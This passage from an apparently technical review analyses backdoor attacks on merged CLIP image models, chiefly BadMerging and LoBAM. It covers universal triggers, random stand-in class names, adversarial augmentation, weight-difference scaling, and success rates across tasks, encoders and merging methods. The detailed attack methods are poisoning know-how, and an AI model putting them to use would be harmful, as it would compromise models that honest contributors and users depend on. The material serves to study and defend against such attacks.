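The coefficient can get much smaller than 0.3 when all the merged models are for the same task, since simple averaging gives each of n models a coefficient of 1/n. As n grows, the older attacks' success rates quickly drop to zero, while BadMerging's stays above 90% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Task vectors for the same task are far from orthogonal (Pawlak and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.56 for CIFAR100), so the pre-trained model is a bad approximation of θ_rest. The attacker instead trains a clean CIFAR100 model first and uses it wherever the method calls for the pre-trained one, reasonably assuming that the honest contributors' models will resemble it.

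Pawlak and colleagues also showed that a backdoor can survive merging without a universal trigger. They subtracted several clean models from a backdoored one, added up the differences, and kept only the weights for which every difference had the same sign. This concentrates the contribution on changes that consistently belong to the backdoor, and summing the differences instead of averaging them makes those changes larger. When one backdoored model was merged with nine clean ones, each with a coefficient of 0.1, even a BadNets backdoor, which uses a fixed pattern, could then survive. LoBAM, the version of the attack for people with limited computing power, similarly multiplies the difference between a backdoored and a clean model before contributing it. Both methods offset the small coefficient by enlarging the weight changes it multiplies, so they depend less on what the trigger does to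 the pre-trained model.

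## Why another contributor's task is harder to reach, and how the attack reaches it

When the target class was "aquarium fish", the attacker had tens of thousands of CIFAR100 photographs, the names of all 99 rival classes, and control over the only CIFAR100 model in the merge. An attacker who wants cars classified as "Acura RL" has none of these. The attacker can find substitutes for some of the missing names and photographs, but can neither remove nor weaken the honest car model in the merge. That model's weights counteract the attack by making the merged model better at recognizing cars, including cars with a trigger on them.

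### Missing information

An off-task attacker would need photographs of many kinds of car, all 196 car names, and the honest car model's task vector to optimize the universal trigger exactly, but has only one class name and a few pictures. This limited access rules out some older attacks. Zhang and colleagues left Label-Consistent and TrojanNN out of their off-task comparison because both need access to the target task.

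The attack is still possible because the text encoder is frozen, so the attacker can compute the vector T("Acura RL"). As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues optimized the patch on CIFAR100 photographs to push triggered features as close as possible to that vector. This requires no other class names and no pictures of cars, but it had limited success. A patch optimized on one kind of image carries over poorly to another, and pushing the features so hard also damages the merged model's accuracy. Their off-task attack instead optimizes the trigger on altered pictures of the target class and adds random class names as alternatives to the target.

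### Opposition from the honest model

In an on-task attack, the skill at the target task comes from the attacker's own task vector, so the attacker can train that skill and the backdoor together and keep the one from cancelling the other. In an off-task attack the skill comes from somebody else:

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ_tgt Δθ_tgt + λ_adv Δθ_adv + (the remaining task vectors)

Here Δθ_tgt is the task vector of the honest model for the target task. That model's contributor trained it to correctly classify the images the attacker wants misclassified.

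The two-dimensional example from the on-task attack shows what this costs. With the universal trigger, an image's scores for the target class and its true class were (0.7, 0.5) in the pre-trained model and (1, 0) in the backdoored one. If the effects of different task vectors on the features simply add up, which is roughly what Zhou and colleagues found for pairs of them, the merged features are

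V_pre + λ_tgt (V_tgt − V_pre) + λ_adv (V_adv − V_pre)

Without an honest model for the target task, and with λ_adv = 0.3, this gives (0.79, 0.35), and the target class leads by 0.44. If the honest model ignores the patch and produces (0, 1), it adds 0.3 · (−0.7, 0.5) at λ_tgt = 0.3, and the merged features become (0.58, 0.50). The target still leads, but only by 0.08. If the backdoored model had reached only (0.9, 0.3) on this image, the result would be (0.55, 0.59) and the attack would fail. Off-task attacks therefore leave much less room for an imperfect backdoor.

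Zhang and colleagues measured something close to this when they tested triggers on merges that did not contain the attacker's model. They wanted to see whether a trigger optimized on the pre-trained model still works when honest task vectors are present. The first and last rows of the table come from that test, and the middle row repeats the trigger-only results from the on-task experiments. All figures are attack success rates in percent.

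| Target class and merge | Task Arithmetic | Ties-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aquarium fish", no CIFAR100 model in the merge | 96.4 | 98.3 | 95.9 | 97.2 |
| "Aquarium fish", honest CIFAR100 model added | 18.2 | 52.3 | 42.2 | 23.2 |
| "Acura RL", honest Cars196 model in the merge | 61.1 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 48.8 |

The off-task trigger did worse than the on-task one in the first row, even though its patch is 50% larger by default. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the target task's own vector being in the merge. But the "Acura RL" trigger was also made with less information, so comparing the first and last rows combines the effects of both difficulties. A merge without a Cars196 model would separate them, but the test did not include such a merge.

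The first two rows give a cleaner comparison, because the attacker had full information in both. This reading is an inference from the trigger's near-total failure against the middle row's CIFAR100 model before merging, which suggests an ordinary model without a working backdoor. If so, the main difference between the rows is one benign task vector for the target task, and adding it lowered the attack's success rate by 46 to 78 percentage points. With ImageNet100, the trigger-only attack had a success rate of 5.8% before merging and 34% under Task Arithmetic.

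Not every additional task vector has this effect. Pawlak and colleagues tested triggers of this kind in merges of only clean models. Adding models of the same task weakened the triggers, but adding models of different tasks did not. The full attack follows the same pattern. With one backdoored CIFAR100 model and five clean models, each with a coefficient of 0.2, it succeeded 99.9% of the time when the clean models were for other tasks and 34.9% when they were also for CIFAR100. For ImageNet100, the success rate fell only from 99.9% to 97.0%. These are on-task attacks, but they test the same thing, because the honest models in the same-task merges had been trained on the images that the attacker wanted misclassified.

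How well an honest model resists the attack seems to depend a lot on its task. Zhu and colleagues ran the off-task attack with CIFAR100 as the adversary task and Cars196 as the target. Their trigger fooled the individual Cars196 model, apparently the specialist before merging, 79.3% of the time, whereas the on-task trigger hardly ever fooled Zhang and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR100 model. The patches differed in size, though, and the Cars196 specialist was fairly weak. It classified only 64% of ordinary car photographs correctly, so it may have had smaller leads for a trigger to overcome. The table also suggests that the task matters, since adding the CIFAR100 model to a Task Arithmetic merge reduced the success rate to 18.2%, while the "Acura RL" trigger still reached 61.1% despite both difficulties.

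The attacker's own weights offset most of this opposition. Once Zhang and colleagues added the backdoored model, the success rate for "Acura RL" under Task Arithmetic was 96.3%. When they also gave the attacker the honest task vectors in advance, it rose to 97.9%. This removed a little under half of the remaining failures, whereas on-task it had removed all of them. Most of the other off-task failures may have occurred because the attacker still lacked the names and images.

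Success rates this close to 100% can hide a difference in difficulty that a weaker version of the attack shows more clearly. Yin and colleagues ran BadMerging on ViT-L/14 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to them. With full fine-tuning, the on-task and off-task success rates were almost equal, at 98.6% and 98.3%. With LoRA, they fell to between 47% and 59% on-task and between 30% and 42% off-task, depending on the size of the correction. Across the three sets of tasks and four merging methods they tried, the off-task rate was lower in 9 of 12 cases and averaged 38.7%, against 44.4% on-task. Part of that gap may come from the choice of target class, which also differed between the two kinds of attack.

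### Random names as stand-ins for unknown rivals

To replace the missing class names, Zhang and colleagues put the target class in a list with names that have nothing to do with it:

C_shadow = [ c, c′₁, …, c′_s ]

The paper calls these shadow classes and gives "apple" and "office" as examples. By default, the attacker draws s = 300 names at random from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attacker uses these names in place of the target task's real ones when optimizing the trigger and in the feature-interpolation loss during fine-tuning, but still trains the legitimate CIFAR100 skill with the real CIFAR100 names.

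The attack uses shadow classes as rivals to the target, even though the baseline attack needs only the target class's vector, because the two training losses behave differently once the target is ahead. Cross-entropy flattens out, as it did in the on-task attack. Raw similarity to T(c) can keep rising until the triggered features point exactly at the text vector, so training continues to distort the encoder long after the target would have won. Zhang and colleagues attribute the resulting damage to abnormal similarity scores between image and text vectors. In their test, the merged model lost an average of 3.43 percentage points of clean accuracy when the attacker maximized similarity directly, and 0.04 points with shadow classes.

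A merged model's creator could easily reject a contribution that lowers accuracy by more than three points. For "Acura RL", the main benefit of shadow classes is that they preserve accuracy. They raised the attack's success rate only from 91.4% to 91.9%, averaged over Task Arithmetic, Ties-Merging and RegMean. Zhang and colleagues credit shadow classes and the altered reference images together with a large improvement in success, but for this target class nearly all of it must come from the images.

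The random names are still useful as competition, and having many of them helps. Suppose a triggered image's scores for random names behave like draws from a single pool. If the target class beats all 300 shadow names but loses to a new name from the same pool, the new name must have the highest score of the 301. Each name is equally likely to score highest, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 301. With only ten shadow names, the limit would be 1 in 11.

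In the real task, the target has to beat every unknown name. For k unknown names, the same argument limits the chance of failure to k/(300 + k), which is 12% for the 42 other signs in GTSRB and 39% for the 195 other cars in Cars196. The true rate could be lower, because training requires the target to win by a clear margin, or higher, because the attacker tunes the trigger against those particular 300 names and some of its success will be specific to them. Zhang and colleagues found that as they increased the number of shadow classes, the success rate rose steadily at first and then levelled off, which is the general shape the argument predicts.

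### When an unknown class is almost the same as the target

The probability argument assumes that the unknown names resemble the random ones, but the names of car models don't. The text vectors for two Acura saloons are much closer to each other than either is to the vector for "apple".

Suppose the target's text vector is (1, 0) and a shadow class's is (0, 1). After training, a triggered image has features (0.87, 0.50). The target's score is 0.87 and the shadow class's is 0.50, so from the attacker's point of view the trigger works well. But the real task also contains a similar class whose text vector is (0.94, 0.34). Its score is

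0.87 × 0.94 + 0.50 × 0.34 ≈ 0.99

and it beats the target easily.

The model assigns an image to the class whose vector is closer in direction. The shadow class is 90° from the target, so the boundary between them lies at 45°, and the triggered image, at 30°, is well within the target's side. The similar class is only 20° from the target, so that boundary lies at 10°. It is harder to find a patch that brings the image within 10° of the target than one that brings it within 45°, and the attacker cannot tell from the shadow list that the closer match is needed.

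Maximizing similarity directly aims for an angle of zero, which would beat every competing class, however close. This may be why this cruder method did almost as well on "Acura RL". Using shadow classes is somewhat less precise but leaves the rest of the model intact.

Classes that closely resemble the target class also strengthen the opposition from an honest contributor's training. Training on Cars196 teaches the image encoder to tell one Acura from another, so the resulting task vector separates images along directions that go untested when the attacker uses random everyday class names.

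Zhang and colleagues found slightly lower success rates on Cars196 and GTSRB than on other target tasks. They attribute this to the many similar classes in both datasets, such as the 120 and 80 km/h speed limits. This explanation fits the cars better than the signs, because the attack is affected by how close other classes are to the target class. Two speed limits can have nearly identical vectors without either being particularly close to a target class such as "stop sign".

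Another of their experiments gives little support to this explanation, even for cars. It used four artificial tasks in which random classes replaced every car except "Acura RL". If competition from similar classes were the main obstacle, the attack should have succeeded noticeably more often on these tasks, but its success rate ranged from 95.8% to 97.6%, compared with 96.3% on Cars196. However, replacing the classes also changed the test images. Triggered photographs of pets and textures look much less like the attacker's pictures of an Acura than photographs of other cars do, which could have cancelled the benefit of removing the similar classes.

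Pawlak and colleagues' results may offer better evidence. For CIFAR100, they averaged results over five target classes: beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. These are all the aquatic mammals in the dataset, so each target had four similar classes. Their ImageNet100 targets were much more varied and included a macaw, an electric ray and a harvestman (an arachnid). The attack on CIFAR100 collapsed when the other models in the merge were also trained on CIFAR100, while the attack on ImageNet100 was barely weakened in the equivalent merge. But when the other models were trained for unrelated tasks, the CIFAR100 attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. Similar classes may therefore matter mainly when an honest model in the merge has learned to tell them apart. However, the two datasets differ in other ways too, and Pawlak and colleagues did not set out to test this.

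### Making the reference images useful

Jia and colleagues' earlier attack on image encoders used the reference images as the destination for triggered images. In a merged CLIP model, T(c) already provides the destination, but the attacker still needs images that resemble those of the target task to train the trigger on. Pictures of an Acura at least show a car on a road, so they have something in common with the photographs that the attacker wants misclassified.

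Unfortunately they are already where the trigger is supposed to move them, because the pre-trained model classifies a picture of an Acura RL as "Acura RL" without any patch. Such images provide almost no training signal. If p is the probability that the model gives to the target class and τ is the temperature, the cross-entropy loss changes with the target's score s_c at the rate

∂CE/∂s_c = −(1 − p)/τ

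At p = 0.99 this is 95 times smaller than at p = 0.05. Zhang and colleagues' optimization procedure can also be set to move on once the model assigns an image to the target class. With that setting, a correctly classified reference image contributes nothing, and even a blank patch would appear to succeed every time.

The attack uses adversarial data augmentation to alter the reference images before optimizing the trigger on them. The attacker crops a random part of a picture, picks one of the shadow classes at random, and adds a perturbation too faint to see that makes the pre-trained model assign the crop to that class. The crop might still look like the front half of an Acura, but the model classifies it as "apple". The attacker then optimizes the trigger patch on a collection of such crops so that the model classifies all of them as "Acura RL" again.

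The perturbation also makes up for a weakness of the shadow classes. In the real task, the target class's strongest competitor for most images is the image's true class. A photograph of a BMW, for example, starts with a high score for "BMW". Shadow classes are random names, so they would all be weak competitors without the perturbation. The perturbation puts one of them in the lead, as the true class normally is, and the trigger has to overcome that lead.

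Zhang and colleagues tested the parts of the method on ViT-B/16, with CIFAR100 as the adversary task and a target class from Cars196. The figures are attack success rates in percent.

| Treatment of the reference images | Task Arithmetic | Ties-Merging | RegMean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Perturbation only | 61.0 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Color changes and perturbation | 58.5 | 39.6 | 45.3 |
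| Random crops and perturbation | 94.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 |

With untreated reference images, the attack barely works. The perturbation accounts for more than half of the final success rate, and cropping for most of the rest. Random color changes also make the images more varied, but they lowered the success rate under all three merging methods, so variety alone doesn't explain why cropping helps. Cropping may help because crops show different parts of the car at different sizes, so a patch that works on all of them can't rely on the whole car being in view. The experiment doesn't show this, and it didn't test cropping without the perturbation.

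Another experiment, on ViT-B/32, added the parts of the method one at a time for "Acura RL" and for "cabin", a class from the scene dataset SUN397. Reference images alone gave poor results, particularly for "cabin", again because the model already classified those images correctly. The large improvement came from adding adversarial data augmentation.

The spoiled images are an imperfect substitute for photographs of other classes. A faint perturbation depends on the exact values of many pixels, so a patch might partly succeed by disrupting those values. That would not help with a real photograph of a BMW, because the model's evidence for "BMW" comes from the shape of the car, and the honest Cars196 model strengthens that evidence. This difference may partly explain why the "Acura RL" trigger did so much worse than the on-task trigger in merges without the attacker's model. Nobody seems to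 have tested this explanation, for instance by giving the attacker a few hundred photographs of other cars and measuring how much the trigger improves.

Zhang and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of reference images and then levelled off, and that a handful was enough for a strong attack. They suggest that additional images make the trigger more general. With only a handful, the result also depends on which images the attacker happens to find, which they give as one reason why success varies more across target classes for off-task attacks than for on-task attacks.

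In stage two, the attacker puts the finished trigger on ordinary CIFAR100 photographs and trains the model to assign them to "Acura RL" ahead of the 300 shadow classes. This stage doesn't use the reference images, so the backdoored model is never trained on the cars in them or on any car with the trigger. The attack works only if what the model learns about the patch on pictures of fish and furniture carries over to cars. It evidently does, presumably because the patch looks the same on both.

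## Off-task success rates across merging methods, target classes and model sizes

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the attack succeeds about nine times in ten, with the trigger carrying over from CIFAR100 classes such as fish and furniture to cars. The merge combines six CLIP models with the ViT-B/32 encoder. The attacker fine-tuned one on CIFAR100, and honest contributors fine-tuned the others on Cars196, SUN397 (scenes), EuroSAT (satellite images), GTSRB and Pets (breeds of cat and dog). The attacker has five pictures of an Acura RL and 300 shadow classes, and the trigger covers 1.5% of the image.

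With Task Arithmetic, the merged model classified 96.3% of triggered Cars196 photographs as "Acura RL". The rate was 95.0% with AdaMerging, 90.8% with Surgery, 90.3% with Ties-Merging and 89.2% with RegMean. Random guessing among the 196 classes would give about 0.5%, and the older attacks did little better. BadNets reached at most 1.4% and Dynamic Backdoor 1.95%, although both used the same shadow classes. Dynamic Backdoor reached 20.9% on the attacker's own task, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to its optimized trigger transferring poorly to another task. The feature-interpolation loss without a universal trigger reached at most 6.6%, while the universal trigger alone did much better.

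The backdoor changed average accuracy on ordinary images by less than 0.1 percentage points with every merging method. Under Task Arithmetic, the merged model correctly classified 64.89% of ordinary car photographs with the backdoor and 64.94% without it.

These success rates are 2 to 9 points below the on-task rates for "aquarium fish", but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable because the off-task patch is 50% larger. Zhang and colleagues found that success rises with patch size until it levels off at around 1.5% of the image, and that an off-task attack needs a slightly larger patch to match an on-task one. With patches of equal size, the gap for these two classes would probably be wider. The target class and the test photographs also differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of attacking another contributor's task.

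### Which merging methods weaken the attack

Zhang and colleagues targeted the class "Acura RL" with seven combinations of encoder and attacker's dataset. Task Arithmetic and AdaMerging gave the two highest success rates in six of the seven. Ties-Merging and RegMean usually gave lower rates, perhaps because they keep the merged model closer to the pre-trained weights and so retain less of the attacker's training. This matters less on the attacker's own task, where the trigger was optimized on the right images and for the right class names. An off-task trigger is less closely matched to its target and must also overcome a benign model fine-tuned on the target task, so it depends more on the attacker's weights.

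Surgery runs on top of AdaMerging, so the two are easy to compare. Adding Surgery lowered the off-task success rate by between 0.2 and 7.9 points in all six combinations that included it. It lowered the on-task rate by at most 1.2 points, and raised it in two of the six. A likely reason for this difference is that Surgery moves the merged model's features back toward those of the individual specialists. For car photographs, the specialist is the honest contributor's Cars196 model, which counteracts the backdoor, while for CIFAR100 photographs it is the attacker's own model. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, and Surgery learns its correction from ordinary images, so its effect on triggered ones is indirect.

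None of this is a defense. Surgery produced the most accurate merged model of the five methods, so a creator might well choose it anyway. The attack on "Acura RL" still succeeded nine times in ten.

### Cars are the hardest target

Zhang and colleagues use "Acura RL" as the target class in most of their off-task experiments, and it is the least favorable to the attacker of the five classes they compared. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the same CIFAR100 attacker with one target class from each honest contributor's task.

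| Target class (task) | Task Arithmetic | Ties-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Acura RL" (Cars196) | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| "Stop sign" (GTSRB) | 99.1 | 96.9 | 92.9 | 97.9 | 96.3 |
| "Bengal" (Pets) | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| "Forest" (EuroSAT) | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| "Cabin" (SUN397) | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

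The off-task attack did better on "forest" and "cabin" (the inside of an airplane) than the on-task attack did on "aquarium fish" with all five merging methods. The larger patch may have helped, but the missing names and photographs evidently did little to weaken the attack on these two classes.

The number of competing classes doesn't explain the order, since SUN397 has 396 other scenes, more than any other task in the merge. Judging only from the attacker's random names, the limit derived earlier would have allowed a failure rate of up to 57%, but the actual rate for "cabin" was at most about 0.5%. Training for a clear win over 300 random names evidently gives a margin large enough to beat hundreds of unknown ones, provided few of them closely resemble the target.

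Within Cars196, the success rate also depends on the target car. Under Task Arithmetic, the attack succeeded 96.3% of the time for the Acura RL, 95.6% for the Porsche Panamera and 86.8% for the Acura Integra Type R, while the rates for three on-task classes were all within two points of one another. One of Zhang and colleagues' explanations for the wider spread is that the cars are similar, but this doesn't obviously explain the gap between the two Acuras, since each has other Acuras among the competing classes. The gap might be due to which five pictures the attacker happened to find, but testing this would require repeating the attack with different pictures of the same car, and the published results give only one figure per class.

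Off-task attacks sometimes succeed more often than on-task attacks in other sets of tasks too. Zhang and colleagues assembled three merges of six tasks each and averaged the off-task success rate over the target tasks in each merge. The averages were 98.9%, 97.5% and 99.7%, against on-task rates of 98.1%, 99.5% and 96.3%. According to the task orders in the paper's appendix, the merge with the highest off-task average was the only one without Cars196.

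### Adding tasks and backdoors

Adding benign models to a merge weakens the off-task attack only slightly. With Task Arithmetic, the success rate for "Acura RL" was 97.2% in a merge of two models, 97.3% with four, 96.3% with six and 93.8% with eight. The on-task attack's success rate fell further, from 100% with two models to 92.5% with eight, slightly below the off-task rate.

Most of the on-task decline came when the last two models were added. According to the appendix, these were trained on STL10 and ImageNet100, which contain everyday objects and animals, much like CIFAR100. Models trained on similar images probably help the merged model recognize CIFAR100 photographs despite the trigger. They would help less with telling cars apart, which would explain why the off-task attack lost only 2.5 points at the same step.

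The test of 5 to 15 backdoors in one contribution is weaker evidence about off-task attacks, because Zhang and colleagues drew the target classes at random from both the attacker's task and the honest contributors' tasks. The average success rate was high, but the rate for a difficult class such as a car could still have been low. Clean accuracy was about 76.3% regardless of the number of backdoors, compared with 76.5% for a clean merge.

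### The attacker's own dataset

The attacker's choice of dataset affected the success rate more than the number of models in the merge did. Averaged over the five merging methods, the attack on "Acura RL" succeeded 97.3% of the time when the attacker's dataset was RESISC45 (aerial photographs), 96.8% with ImageNet100, 92.3% with CIFAR100 and 89.0% with SVHN (street photographs of house numbers). The lowest rate for any single merging method was 85.1%, for SVHN with Surgery.

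The attack worked best when the attacker used RESISC45's aerial photographs of places such as harbors and farmland, even though these look nothing like the cars in the target task. Image resolution may be one reason. The pictures in CIFAR100 and SVHN are only 32 pixels wide, so they look blurred when enlarged to the 224 pixels that the encoder expects, while those in RESISC45 and ImageNet100 are much sharper. In the second stage, an attacker with blurred pictures trains the encoder to respond to a sharp patch on a blurred background, and this response may transfer less well to detailed photographs of cars. Four datasets are too few to establish this, and they differ in many other ways.

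### The gap on a larger encoder

The gap in success rate between on-task and off-task attacks widens on ViT-L/14. In ViT model names, B and L stand for "base" and "large", and the number is the width in pixels of the square tiles the encoder divides an image into. The table gives success rates in percent for a CIFAR100 attacker targeting "aquarium fish" (on-task) and "Acura RL" (off-task).

| Encoder | Attack | Task Arithmetic | Ties-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
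|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | On-task | 98.1 | 99.3 | 96.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Off-task | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | On-task | 99.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | Off-task | 94.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 95.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | On-task | 94.5 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Off-task | 88.4 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 80.7 |

Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14 lowered the on-task attack's success rate by about half a point on average and the off-task attack's by almost eight. The gap reached 19 points with RegMean (98.2% against 79.0%) and 17 with Surgery (98.1% against 80.7%). These results also fit worst with Zhang and colleagues' summary of their attacks as more than 90% successful.

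They give the same explanation as for the on-task attack, that the larger encoder inherently resists triggers better. The ViT-B/16 results help to rule out small tiles alone as the reason. That model's tiles are almost as small as those of ViT-L/14, yet its off-task success rates were slightly higher on average than those of ViT-B/32. The pre-training method doesn't seem to matter much either. The off-task attack succeeded 87.8% to 98.5% of the time with MetaCLIP, a ViT-B/32 model trained on differently selected data.

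The best evidence that larger models resist off-task triggers comes from Zhu and colleagues. Their trigger succeeded only 0.4% of the time on the benign ViT-L/14 specialist for cars, compared with 79.3% on the ViT-B/32 one. However, the larger specialist also classified 84% of ordinary car photographs correctly, compared with 64% for the smaller one, so its resistance may come from recognizing cars better rather than from size itself.

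This version of the explanation would also account for why the large encoder weakened the off-task attack but not the on-task one. If the encoder simply resisted all triggers, both attacks should have suffered. But an on-task attacker can train that resistance away, while an off-task attacker faces an honest specialist model, which a larger encoder makes stronger.

However, a large encoder doesn't protect every class. When Yin and colleagues ran BadMerging on ViT-L/14 with full fine-tuning and a target class from SUN397, the off-task attack succeeded 98.3% of the time, almost exactly as often as the on-task one. Some of the other models in their merge were different, so the comparison is loose. But the result is consistent with those on ViT-B/32, where scenes were much easier targets than cars. It suggests that the 79% figure is due more to a difficult class on a large encoder than to a general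 weakness of off-task attacks.

### Attackers with little computing power

BadMerging did far worse when Yin and colleagues used LoRA, which takes less computing power than fully fine-tuning a large encoder. With a rank of 8 (the rank sets the size of LoRA's correction to the weights), the attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to 35.3% off-task and from 98.6% to 57.3% on-task. They suggest that LoRA changes the weights too little. Measured by the square root of the summed squares of all the weight changes, the off-task attacker's model was 172 away from the pre-trained model after full fine-tuning and 6.5 away with LoRA.

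Their attack, LoBAM, compensates by enlarging the weight difference between a backdoored model and a clean one that the attacker trained on the same data. This strengthens the backdoor while leaving the legitimate skill roughly as it was:

θ_upload = θ_benign + λ(θ_malicious − θ_benign), with λ > 1

In LoBAM, λ is the attacker's own multiplier, separate from the merging coefficients. With Task Arithmetic on ViT-L/14, LoBAM's off-task success rate was 99.0% for a class from SUN397, 99.9% for one from Pets and 97.2% for one from Cars196. Its off-task attacks were at almost no disadvantage, averaging 93.4% success compared with 93.5% on-task over three sets of tasks and four merging methods.

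As a control, Yin and colleagues multiplied all of the malicious model's weights by a constant, and the attack's success rate fell below 1% when the constant exceeded 2. They take this as evidence that the attacker has to single out the weights responsible for the backdoor. But the control, as they define it, also multiplies the pre-trained weights, which would damage any network. A more informative control would have scaled up only the attacker's task vector.

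AdaMerging resisted LoBAM better than the other methods. LoBAM's off-task success rate was 71.4% for the SUN397 class, 75.3% for the Cars196 class and 89.9% for the Pets class, and the on-task rates were similar. Yin and colleagues don't explain this resistance, though AdaMerging learns its coefficients from data and may have given the attacker's unusual task vector less weight. The resistance disappeared with smaller encoders. It also disappeared on ViT-L/14 when the honest contributors used LoRA too, with off-task success rates of at least 98.3%.

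The second result is probably due to the size of the attacker's weight changes. With a moderate multiplier, LoBAM's upload is about as far from the pre-trained model as an honest, fully fine-tuned one (57 against 62). If honest contributors use LoRA, their weight changes are presumably several times smaller, so the attacker's changes dominate the merge. However, any creator who compared the sizes of the task vectors would notice that the attacker's was unusually large.

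### Reruns by other researchers

Zhu and colleagues reran both attacks in 2026 to test their defense. Without any defense, BadMerging succeeded 98.4% of the time for "Acura RL" with a CIFAR100 attacker, ViT-B/32 and Task Arithmetic, slightly more often than in the original experiment. On ViT-L/14 it succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 88.4% originally, so both studies found a lower rate on the larger encoder. But with Ties-Merging, the rate was 99.7%, more than nine points above the original.

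They also tried combinations that the original paper had not. The attack succeeded 96.4% of the time with simple averaging and 99.8% with Della-Merging, which randomly drops weight changes and is more likely to drop small ones. An attacker whose own task was CIFAR10 got the merged model to predict "Acura RL" 94.9% of the time, and one whose task was SVHN got it to predict "automobile", a CIFAR10 class, every time. When two attackers with different target tasks contributed to the same merge, the success rates were 89.5% for "Acura RL" and 94.3% for "automobile", both lower than with a single attacker.

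The exact percentages are hard to compare because the rerun's merged models were much less accurate than the original ones. Under Task Arithmetic they averaged 63.6% on the six tasks, while Zhang and colleagues' backdoored merge averaged 76.6%. On traffic signs the figures were 43% and 75%. The rerun's individual traffic-sign model was 94% accurate, so something about the merging, perhaps the coefficients, must have differed. If the benign models had less influence on the merged model, they would have counteracted the attack less. Zhu and colleagues also followed the original code in at least one part of the attack, so they did not rebuild it entirely from scratch.

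LoBAM did somewhat worse when rerun than Yin and colleagues had reported, which was at least 99.8% with the same encoder and merging method. In the rerun, its off-task success rates with Task Arithmetic were 99.8% for "automobile" and either 86.1% or 92.7% for "Acura RL", depending on the attacker's dataset. The rerun used a fixed multiplier from the bottom of the range that LoBAM normally searches, which may have left the backdoor too weak for "Acura RL", the harder class.

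A 2025 rerun of BadMerging by Pawlak and colleagues covered only on-task attacks, but it shows that the attack's success can vary widely between studies. When they merged one backdoored CIFAR100 model with nine clean ones for the same task, the attack succeeded 27.3% of the time on average (standard deviation 12.1 points), whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported more than 90% in merges of this kind. The rerun's average for ImageNet100 was 84.0%. The evidence on off-task attacks against cars is narrower, since Zhang and colleagues tried only three of the 196 car models and Zhu and colleagues reused one of them, the Acura RL.

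## How much of the off-task effect comes from the trigger alone

An off-task attacker optimizes the trigger on the public pre-trained model before training any backdoor, so the trigger may also fool models that nobody has tampered with. A pattern that does this is an adversarial patch, which exploits a weakness left by ordinary training. With a backdoor in the strict sense, someone has trained the weights to respond to the pattern. Either can make a merged model classify a BMW as "Acura RL", and BadMerging combines them.

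The difference matters most for the remedy, because the merged model's creator can stop an attack that depends on the attacker's weights by finding the malicious model and leaving it out. Leaving it out does not help if the attack depends on the patch, and somebody who never contributed anything can then use the same trigger.

The effect of the trigger alone also matters for deciding who is responsible. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an honest provider could use their attack as a watermark, by planting a backdoor in a model before releasing it and later testing whether somebody's merged model responds to the trigger. Their on-task trigger succeeded 96.4% of the time in a merge that contained no CIFAR100 model, so a provider who relied on this test would accuse people who had never used the model.

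Two differences separate the effects. Let S₁ be the attack success rate in the merge with the attacker's model, S₀ the success rate of the same trigger in a comparable merge without a backdoor, and b the share of images without a trigger that the model assigns to the target class anyway. Then

patch effect = S₀ − b

backdoor effect = S₁ − S₀

A comparable merge could either leave out the attacker's model or replace it with an honest model for the same task. The two choices give somewhat different results.

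### Each half of the attack on its own

Zhang and colleagues tested the universal trigger and the feature-interpolation loss separately, with "Acura RL" as the target class. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Attacker's dataset and method | Task Arithmetic | Ties-Merging | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100, trigger only | 48.4 | 54.5 | 57.5 | 37.2 | 29.4 |
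| CIFAR100, loss only | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR100, both | 96.3 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 95.0 | 90.8 |
| ImageNet100, trigger only | 53.0 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 43.8 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet100, loss only | 5.4 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet100, both | 99.8 | 97.8 | 95.8 | 98.1 | 92.3 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither the trigger nor the loss works by itself. This is fair for the loss, which does little better than BadNets, but it understates the effect of the trigger, which alone succeeded against the Task Arithmetic merge 48.4% of the time, when random guessing would give about 0.5%. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try several times or who needs the model to fail only occasionally.

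With Task Arithmetic and CIFAR100, the optimized trigger and the loss have separate success rates that add up to 55%, but the full attack reaches 96.3%. The extra 41 points come from images that neither could move far enough alone. There is no single correct figure for the trigger's share, because adding the loss gains about 6 points without an optimized trigger and 48 with one.

The trigger's share of the effect also depends on the merging method. With a CIFAR100 attacker, the trigger alone achieves 64% of the full attack's success rate under RegMean, 60% under Ties-Merging, 50% under Task Arithmetic, 39% under AdaMerging and 32% under Surgery. The attack depends less on the attacker's training under RegMean and Ties-Merging, which stay closer to the pre-trained weights, than under AdaMerging and Surgery. The extreme case is Surgery with an ImageNet100 attacker, where the trigger alone succeeds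 15% of the time and the full attack succeeds 92% of the time.

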